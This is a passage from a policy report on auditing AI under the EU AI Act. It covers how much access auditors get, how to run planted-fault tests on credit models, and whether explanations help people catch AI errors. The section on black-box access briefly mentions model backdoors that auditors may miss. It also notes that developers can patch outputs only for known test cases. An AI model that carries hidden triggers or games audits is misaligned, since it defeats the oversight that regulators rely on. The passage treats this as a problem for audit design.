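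Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may extend to the model's weights and to everything the developer's employees can use. The Commission may also inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. Experts could then, for example, suppress an internal feature and check whether the answer changes.

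The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection and require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's queries. A developer who could read those logs might work out what the Commission was testing for.

| Who asks | What they may obtain | Condition | Explanation methods this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Data sets | Relevant and necessary | None on the model, but searches for shortcuts in the data |
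| Notified body | Its own tests | Developer's tests unsatisfactory | Black-box methods |
| Notified body | Trained model and parameters | Necessary, with other reasonable means exhausted | All families |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets | Relevant and necessary | None on the model, unless it can also query the system |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | Necessary, with other tests exhausted or insufficient | Unclear, as the code may not include the parameters |
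| Commission, for general-purpose models | Anything from queries to weights and internal state | Information insufficient, or a systemic risk to investigate | All families |

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They may, for example, overlook a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

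Querying a system also doesn't let an auditor test its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. And a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without correcting the model's reasoning. Casper and colleagues add that black-box explanation methods are often unreliable.

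"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends giving auditors white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. It also recommends that auditors state what access they had, because a clean report means less if the auditor could only query the model.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. They note that auditors can use the same approach on any type of model and repeat queries easily, and that the results show how the system behaves, whereas an explanation of its internals may be wrong.

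The experiments so far only partly support Casper and colleagues. Much of their argument concerns attacks on the model and fine-tuning (further training that can bring out dormant abilities), which are not explanation methods. In the auditing games, tools for examining a language model's internals added little for investigators who could already question the model. So for explanation methods, the Act's order of access looks better than the title of their paper suggests. Their case for access to data is stronger, because knowing where the data came from would have exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts.

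### Secrecy, security and cost

Cen and Alur observe that the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to resist giving such access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that deeper access could allow theft or sabotage of assets critical to national security, but argues that higher levels of assurance will probably require that access.

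Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its parameters. Such access would be enough for mechanistic interpretability and gradient-based methods. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a company's own auditors. Only technical evaluators would handle the weights, in a clean room with no outside network connection and no way to export data.

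Secure hardware could hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested such a system with the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in production. Clean rooms seem more realistic for now.

Running these methods can also take a long time, even for a modest credit model. KernelSHAP might try 2,000 combinations of inputs for each applicant and average each over 100 reference applicants, which makes 200,000 predictions per explanation. Explaining 500 applicants would take 100 million predictions. Run one after another at a hundredth of a second each, they would take more than eleven days. A developer who capped the number of queries per hour could stretch that to months, and Annex VII contains no power like the Commission's to set a minimum speed.

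### The French experiment with credit models

*ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022) describes a trial of black-box explanation that the French financial supervisor, the ACPR, ran in June and July 2021. Four lenders, named in ACPR (2021) as BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Crédit, trained nine models on real data. The models had 7 to 322 inputs and resembled those that banks were using or about to use.

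Teams of professionals, researchers and students had two days to explain the models. They could submit a customer's details through an interface and receive a probability of default, but they could not see the models or their training data. The banks supplied anonymised test cases.

SHAP was the most prominent method, despite its heavy use of computing time. Many teams also trained a simpler model to imitate the hidden one, which requires a great many queries and has no benefit if the hidden model is also simple. The teams struggled to identify the type of model, so they could not use methods designed for a particular type. None of them looked for regions with little data, although Dupont thinks they might have found interesting anomalies there.

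One task was close to a test with a planted fault. The teams received two models of the same type with 63 inputs and had to work out how they differed. The difference was a bias that the organisers had introduced through the training data. A real certifier would rarely have such a pair to compare. The jury judged technical achievement, innovation, presentation and regulatory value, so a team could win a prize without identifying the bias.

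The banks had volunteered for the Tech Sprint, which was not an inspection, and the instructions excluded the question of whether the models' predictions were justified. The ACPR's innovation unit had only started to consider how to audit AI during supervisory work, which Dupont calls "a very nascent field". Still, the event showed that a supervisor can arrange for outsiders to test banks' models without revealing the models' parameters.

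### Outside assessors at AI companies

Some AI companies have voluntarily let outsiders test their most advanced models. Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that the publicly known audits of this kind had relied on querying the models and reading limited documentation, such as model cards, which summarise a model's properties. Assessors with only that access could not have used gradient-based or mechanistic methods.

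Publication is evidently also contested. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report about a fight over what independent reviews make public.

These assessors do not certify that a model meets requirements set by law or by a standard, and the companies do not need their approval to sell it. The companies also decide which assessors to admit. These audits are therefore weak precedents for independent assessment, and those limited to queries set no precedent for white-box methods.

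### What an authority's own test might look like

In this hypothetical example, a financial supervisor wants to know whether a credit model with forty inputs penalises people for where they live.

1. **Freeze the version.** The developer sets aside one version of the model, and the supervisor records a digital fingerprint of its files so that nobody can swap it unnoticed.
2. **Fix the methods and data.** Before seeing any results, the supervisor chooses two explanation methods that work differently, a reference group and 2,000 past applicants, including enough from small groups. It decides that a shift of more than 5 points in the score will count as an effect. The developer does not see this plan.
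3. **Check the tools on a copy with a planted fault.** The supervisor adds a rule to a copy of the model that deducts 15 points in certain districts. It makes 20 such copies, each with a different fault, and leaves 20 others unchanged except for a new label. The analysts don't know which are which. If they miss most of the faults or suspect most of the unchanged copies, the supervisor changes the tools and starts this step again.
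4. **Run the tools on the frozen version.** Suppose both methods rank postcode among the top three inputs for 140 applicants.
5. **Confirm the suspicion by changing inputs.** The supervisor resubmits those 140 applications with five other postcodes each and leaves everything else alone. The score moves by more than 5 points for 96 of them, and 22 refusals become approvals.
6. **Ask the developer to respond.** The developer may have a lawful reason for the effect, or may be able to show that the altered applications were unrealistic.

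The planted faults limit what a clean result can prove. Even if the analysts found all 20, the supervisor could conclude with 95% confidence only that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar faults, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. The supervisor would learn nothing about how well they detect other kinds of fault. An added rule may also be easier to detect than a learned bias, so a more careful supervisor would train some faulty copies from scratch, which requires the training data and more computing time.

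The supervisor could also skip the explanation methods here. Trying five other values for each of forty inputs on all 2,000 applicants takes 400,000 queries, far fewer than the SHAP calculation above. This direct search could miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together, but it would clearly reveal a single postcode penalty. Explanation methods are easier to justify when a model takes images, because nobody can usefully vary every pixel.

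If the developer cannot justify the effect, the supervisor can base its decision on the fifth step. A notified body in the same position must give detailed reasons for refusing a certificate. A finding such as "22 refusals became approvals" is a much better reason than a chart.

### Staff, independence and liability

Running explanation methods takes staff who can choose the methods, plant the faults and recognise odd results. *Article 31* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires notified bodies to have permanent access to enough technical and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI. A notified body may hire outsiders for a test, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work, including any SHAP charts they produce.

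This expertise may be scarce, since the 2026 amendment urges the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical staff. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI. It also points out that outsiders can audit a system that nobody can explain, provided its records, logs and data are in order. An authority with few specialists might do better to insist on orderly records, logs and data than to run explanation methods itself.

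Assessors need independent data as well as independent staff. Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, expects its members to need access to manufacturers' data and sometimes to independent data sets for additional testing (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, position paper, 2025). If every X-ray in the manufacturer's data carries the same hospital tag, a notified body that uses only those X-rays cannot tell what the model does when the tag is missing.

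Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the developers they assess and bans activities, such as consultancy, that might compromise their judgement. Yet developers choose their notified body and normally pay its fees, so a body that runs unusually demanding tests may lose customers. If every notified body had to run the same minimum test, developers would have less to gain by shopping around. Under the consultancy ban, a notified body may tell a developer that its model relies on image borders, but it should probably not help retrain the model.

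When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, it has to consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Someone who has tested models for a developer has relevant experience, but would have to disclose that work.

Liability may discourage certifiers from running their own tests. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. If a system fails after certification, a notified body that only read the developer's file can blame the file, but a claimant can challenge the notified body's own test if it ran one and missed the fault.

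In a 2017 case about faulty breast implants, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to examine devices itself, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left the conditions for liability to national law. The ruling concerned older medical device rules, but if courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a suspicious heatmap could count as such evidence. A certifier that ran an explanation method and ignored the heatmap might then be more exposed to liability than one that never ran it. A fixed procedure for following up suspicions would reduce that risk, and insurers might well demand one.

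### Public laboratories, private assessors or reruns

**A public laboratory** could bring scarce specialists together, keep a library of models with planted faults and avoid depending on developers' fees. The legal basis partly exists, since the European Commission's *Article 84* page says that the Commission must designate at least one EU testing support structure for AI. But these structures mainly serve market surveillance authorities, so their tests would usually come after a product is on sale. A single laboratory could also become a bottleneck, and it would still need radiologists or pilots to recognise strange results in their fields.

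**Accredited private assessors** can handle more products and often know a sector well. Notified bodies for medical devices, for example, already employ people who understand the equipment. But even accredited assessors have a commercial relationship with the developer, which is their weakness. A regulator would have to check their tools as well as their paperwork, for example by occasionally sending them a model with a planted fault.

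**Rerunning the developer's analysis** is the cheapest option and needs the least judgement. A certifier could repeat a random tenth of the developer's explanations and compare the results. A plain rerun keeps the developer's baseline, so the certifier should also change one setting, such as the reference group, and ask the developer to explain any difference.

These options can be combined. Notified bodies could rerun a sample of every developer's analysis and run their own tests only on products that raise a specific suspicion or could have severe consequences, while a public laboratory checked the tools they used. The 2026 amendment already divides some of the work in a similar way. For high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, a notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf, and the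 developer pays the notified body directly. A public authority therefore controls who does the testing, and the Commission can withdraw the task from a notified body that does it badly.

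## Do explanations built into a product help its users?

A certifier that never runs an explanation method may still have to approve a product that shows explanations to its users. The usual justification for these explanations is that they support human oversight, since someone who can see why a system made a recommendation should be better at noticing when it is wrong. Controlled experiments have tested this, with mostly disappointing results.

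An explanation could help in at least three ways. In lending, it might help a loan officer understand the model well enough to predict its next score. It might also help the officer make better decisions, including by overruling the model when it is wrong. And it might help a refused applicant contest the decision. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

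*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 people, which shows that people can understand a model well and still oversee it poorly. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's whole formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight.

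People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no more likely to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, although the formula showed where the mistake came from. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared.

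The formula was already a perfectly faithful explanation, so greater faithfulness could not have helped. A short warning about an unusual input helped users more, which gives some support to the input checks that EASA lists among its explainability objectives.

Counterfactuals may be better than heatmaps at showing people how an image model works. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw either counterfactual images or heatmaps from two common methods. The counterfactual group scored better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the apartment experiments suggest that better understanding does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

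### Doctors with a biased assistant

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested oversight more directly in an experiment published in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians worked through nine written cases; 226 received the AI's advice with explanations, and 231 received the advice alone. The explanations were heatmaps over the patient's chest X-ray.

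Some of the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The table's figures come from Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, with accuracy calculated from the rounded baseline.

| Advice | Change in accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 73% |
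| Accurate model | +2.9 points | 76% |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points | 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | 62% |
| Biased model with heatmap | Heatmaps did not repair the loss | |

Some of the biased models' heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these heatmaps and had the training to recognise the problem still followed the models' advice.

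One possible reason is that bias is a pattern across patients, and a doctor sees one patient at a time. A certifier's specialist who reviews 500 heatmaps may notice that they keep highlighting bones, while a doctor who sees one such heatmap could easily dismiss it as a quirk of the software. The experiment used written cases in a survey. With a real patient, clinicians might be more careful, but they might also have less time.

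The same review of medical imaging describes a smaller study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked in that order, so practice may explain part of that gain.

### Better decisions, or more agreement?

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in the studies it reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than either the people alone or the people and the AI together. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, whether or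 not it helped them to think.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence (its estimated chance of being right). Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was a set of highlighted phrases.

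On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People got 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

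The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were easy to spot, and that participants therefore learned to rely on the AI less.

These results are several years old, but later work has found similar ones. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved people's accuracy by about half a standard deviation over no help, but by only 0.09 standard deviations over the same kind of advice without explanations. On the beer reviews, where participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, the smaller gain would be roughly half a percentage point.

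Even this may overstate the benefit, since the gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05, which is not statistically significant, in those with the lowest. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly from one another. An average can hide real benefits in particular settings, and Haag counted only accuracy on classification tasks, so the analysis does not rule out gains in speed or long-term learning. But it gives a certifier no reason to assume that an explanation improves decisions without evidence that it does.

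### When a language model explains its advice

Language models produce explanations in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a SHAP chart and perhaps easier to believe. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A language model supplied an answer to each question, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources or both. The researchers had arranged for half the answers to be wrong, without telling the participants.

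| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, as oversight requires.

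An explanation can therefore improve users' overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and people behave as they did in this experiment. With the answer alone, they would get about 627 questions right, including 22 that the AI got wrong. With an explanation added, they would get about 721 right, including only 17 that the AI got wrong. A regulator who wanted the explanation as a safeguard should worry about that drop, even though the developer could truthfully advertise the gain in overall accuracy.

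The experiment used questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the low figures in the last column are not typical. Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any, though people who check sources may be more careful anyway.

A few of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 16.7% of the time when it was consistent. So a wrong explanation can help if the reader can see that it is wrong, but better models will presumably make fewer such obvious mistakes.

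The most favourable recent trial is reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). It gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, a model well behind the current generation, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

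Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise bad advice. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the lists, but not when it is compared with a diagnosis alone. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 80.0% of the time with a list, 30.6% with only a diagnosis and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning.

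Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But the researchers found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, though this analysis excluded the cases where AI support made the most difference. The trial had only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, so it justifies a larger trial but doesn't settle the question.

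The trial shows that the format of an explanation matters. The list of possible diagnoses resembles what doctors are taught to draw up, yet it led them to follow bad advice. A developer would not have discovered this by asking radiologists which format they found helpful, because they rated all the formats about equally.

### What makes an explanation useful

The explanations that improved oversight in these experiments mostly gave people something to check, such as a source to open, two numbers to compare or a book review to reread. A heatmap over an X-ray gives a doctor much less to check, because judging whether the highlighted area should have influenced the model's output may be as hard as making the diagnosis.

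Whether explanations help may also depend on feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies to see when people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better, by 0.30, but the uncertainty range of −0.18 to 0.48 includes no benefit.

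Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every review, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of a confidence score. Feedback is also scarce in some of the jobs that regulators worry about most. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

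Time pressure and the order in which people work affect how they use a model's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found over-reliance in some studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. In one of the apartment experiments, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who were then shown its formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A product could require users to record their own estimates first, though this would slow them down.

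**Expertise** has a less consistent effect. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises research in which explanations helped less experienced staff and were useful in ambiguous cases, but took effort to use and could reinforce what people already believed. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that whether the AI was right and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand affected results more consistently than explainability or expertise did.

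Some evidence suggests that explanations do help users. The review of AI in healthcare describes a clinician study in which explanations made participants better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. On some tasks both they and the AI were wrong at first, but the explanation of the AI's wrong answer led them to the right one. So explanations can improve oversight, but nobody can yet predict reliably when they will.

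### Can a refused applicant act on an explanation?

Someone who has been refused a loan or benefits wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what they can do about it. They are not making a decision with the AI. None of the experiments above tested whether explanations help people answer these questions, and none of their participants had been refused anything.

The closest evidence comes from legal experts. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), they assessed explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrasting cases with a different outcome. The study drew on nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged compliance with EU data protection law largely by whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights,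 and no type of explanation clearly passed.

Nine experts are a very small sample, and they were judging on behalf of applicants. Still, if people who work on AI and the law struggle with a SHAP chart, most borrowers are unlikely to do better. A trial with refused applicants could show whether a plainer explanation solves the problem.

The information an applicant needs also depends on what they want to do with it. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because its records count an adult son who moved out last year. An explanation that ranks household size as the most important factor is true, but the claimant may not realise that the office has the wrong number. Telling the claimant that the office counted four people would reveal the error, and this requires no explanation method.

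Someone whose data are correct needs to know which changes would reverse the decision, but an accurate answer can still be useless to them. In the points-based credit model described earlier, the refused applicant would have passed with an income of €47,500 instead of €30,000, or with no missed payments and an income of €32,500. Only the second is something most people could hope to achieve.

A loan applicant who thinks the lending rule itself is unlawful needs to know whether the model uses postcodes, and probably how it treats other applicants. An explanation of one refusal rarely includes this information, and the lender has little reason to volunteer it.

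### What a certifier would have to test

A certifier can confirm in minutes that a product displays an explanation, but finding out whether the explanation helps requires an experiment with people like the product's future users, such as radiologists with a normal caseload. The certifier would randomly assign participants to see the AI's advice with or without the explanation. Another group should see the advice with a cheaper aid, such as a confidence score or a warning about unusual inputs, because an explanation that does no better than the cheaper aid may not be worth its cost.

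A test of whether explanations help users has to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so the study cannot show whether users judged the advice better or just followed it more often. The wrong advice should include both isolated errors and a consistent bias like the one Jabbour and colleagues built in. The certifier would then report separately how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice.

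It could also give one group false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons given for an AI's insulin doses so that they no longer matched the patient, without telling the doctors. The test covered only ten cases, but the method would transfer easily to other products. If users are as confident and accurate with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the real ones are not informing their decisions.

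Such a test requires a fair number of people. Suppose users catch 40% of the AI's errors without explanations and the developer expects 50% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the certifier would need about 385 decisions per group on cases where the AI's advice is wrong. If each person sees ten such cases, each group needs 39 people. But one person's decisions tend to be correlated, and even a modest correlation of 0.1 would raise that number to about 73. Recruiting that many radiologists for each group would be expensive, though a lender could probably find enough loan officers.

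To test explanations meant for applicants, the certifier could give volunteers realistic application files, each with a refusal and its explanation, and plant errors in some of the files. It would count how many volunteers with a planted error find it and ask for the right correction, and how many of the others can name a change that would reverse the decision. The certifier can check a suggested change by making it and resubmitting the application to the model.

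## Should the law make explainability a compulsory product feature?

Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch an AI system's mistakes, so the case for requiring them in products can't rest on human oversight alone. But applicants who are refused credit need reasons they can contest, and supervisors need some way to see what a lender's model does. Legislators could choose among four rules, which would demand very different things from a company that sells a neural credit model.

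| Rule | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Every regulated system must produce explanations | Build in a function that gives reasons for each score |
| High-stakes uses must employ inherently interpretable models | Replace the neural network with something like a scorecard |
| Developers must meet performance and testing requirements only | Show that the scores are accurate enough, overall and for each group of applicants |
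| Developers must supply explanations only for purposes that the law names | Supply, for example, the reasons an applicant needs to spot wrong data, or the summary a supervisor needs to check for discrimination |

### Explanations from every system

Pavlidis sees opacity as the common factor in most criticisms of AI, because it makes bias and violations of rights harder to find, prevent and reduce. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that people need the rationale for a decision, not just information about it, because accountability requires that they can question its logic. A universal rule would also avoid disputes over which systems are important enough to explain, and developers would know about the duty before choosing a type of model.

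Authorities depend less on explanations than this suggests, since they can resubmit an application with a different postcode and see whether the score changes. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) raise a deeper objection in *The Case Against Explainability*. They find that the legal duty to give reasons has four functions. It makes officials and judges decide more carefully, helps the person affected to appeal, and shows respect for people as autonomous agents. It also strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily when they are given reasons for it.

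Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that using software to describe a model's output afterwards does not make its decisions more careful. They also argue that explanation methods produce clues for experts, which are little use in an appeal, and they doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy. The one purpose they leave for explanations is to strengthen a decision's authority, which can happen whether or not the decision is right. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request if it came with a "placebic" (essentially empty) justification. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do users more harm than good.

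This argument treats the machine as the decision-maker, but a bank chooses its model, and its managers care what the refusal letters say. If a bank had to give "your postcode" as a reason in thousands of letters, it might well remove postcode from the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that a duty to explain might affect designers and deployers, but they expect the effect to be small and offer no evidence for this. They also acknowledge they have no alternative to propose.

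In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski of the University of Warsaw calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because the company formally complies while the consumer learns nothing they can act on. He wants a refused applicant to get a legal justification instead, which sets out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and the argument that leads from them to the refusal. A judge doesn't have to explain the brain activity behind a ruling, but a judge who relies on an expert's report can't simply write that the expert decided. Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that buys its scores from a credit agency.

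A justification can also misrepresent why a decision was made. A bank could truthfully cite two missed payments and the relevant clause of its lending policy, even though the applicant's postcode pushed the score below the pass mark. Górski suggests that language models, supported by a layer of logical rules, could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, but warns that language models can present false information as fact. Someone would still have to check that the bank's justification matches what its scoring model does.

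If the law requires only an explanation, companies will produce explanations just to comply. A stricter law could specify what recipients must be able to do with the explanation, such as find a wrong figure in their file, and let certifiers fail products whose users cannot do it. Once explanations are required for a specific purpose, it is hard to see why systems without such a purpose should have to provide them.

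### Readable models for high-stakes uses

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid unfaithful explanations by not using models that need explaining. An explanation that approximates a black box could replace it if the match were perfect, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which. Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions", which would at least keep refusal letters from presenting them as explanations.

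At least for tables of data with meaningful columns, Rudin rejects the obvious objection that readable models are less accurate. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from a Florida county, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. The long form also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

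An interpretable model that matches COMPAS is weak evidence about modern machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid is more persuasive. Different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data, and being able to read the results led the team to correct the data and improve the predictions significantly.

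The evidence varies with the type of data:

- **Tables.** A paper on *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* agrees with Rudin that the superiority of black boxes is a myth. Large credit files may be an exception. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, predicted credit card defaults with a complex model that had 518 inputs and a linear one that had five. The simple model's squared error was 18% higher. But five inputs make a weak opponent, and a carefully built scorecard with twenty might come much closer.
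- **Images.** Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains here, but believes that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.
- **Genetic data.** *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* warns that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems.
- **Language.** No readable model can do what large language models do. These models have taken on many more tasks since 2018, when Rudin had yet to meet a high-stakes use that needed a black box.

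Legislators would also have to define "interpretable". Rudin says that no definition fits every field, and *No silver bullet*, a reply to this line of argument, doubts that researchers will ever agree on a rigorous one. It argues that even models called interpretable, such as decision trees, need explaining. A developer could submit a tree with 200 conditions, each readable on its own, that nobody could understand as a whole.

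Rudin's stricter suggestion is to ban black boxes from high-stakes uses only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A product could then become illegal a year after going on sale because a competitor had found such a model. Someone would also have to decide how close in performance counts as "equally well". Rudin's milder suggestion is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This is close to what several German certification bodies asked for, and it would be a small burden. Developers have little incentive to build a good interpretable rival to their own product, though Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to encourage some care.

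Another obstacle is that a company that charges for each prediction cannot easily sell a three-rule list that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying the creator a lump sum and publishing the model, which could work for courts and public hospitals. But she concedes that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from useful work.

### Testing without explanations

The case for relying on tests is strongest in medicine. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, point out that a substantial share of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised use black-box models. Requiring explanations of these models would in practice mean adding post-hoc ones, which they advise against. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports their view that doctors would gain only "ersatz understanding", because the black box would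 still make the decision and its users would wrongly believe they understood it better. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, favour rigorous validation instead.

A duty to use readable models could also lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque model misses 5 cancers in every 100 and the best readable one misses 8. Requiring the readable model would leave three more cancer patients in every hundred without an early diagnosis. The genomics review cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if nobody can read it. The readable model could still give better results if doctors caught more of its mistakes, but this needs testing. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the formula corrected its worst error less often.

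Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explainability methods in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* against critics who think them too unreliable for guidelines and standards. The COVID-19 X-ray models are one good argument for the methods, since models that rely on some shortcuts can still pass validation at new hospitals.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations "can and should be used to audit and monitor these systems" for flaws and biases.

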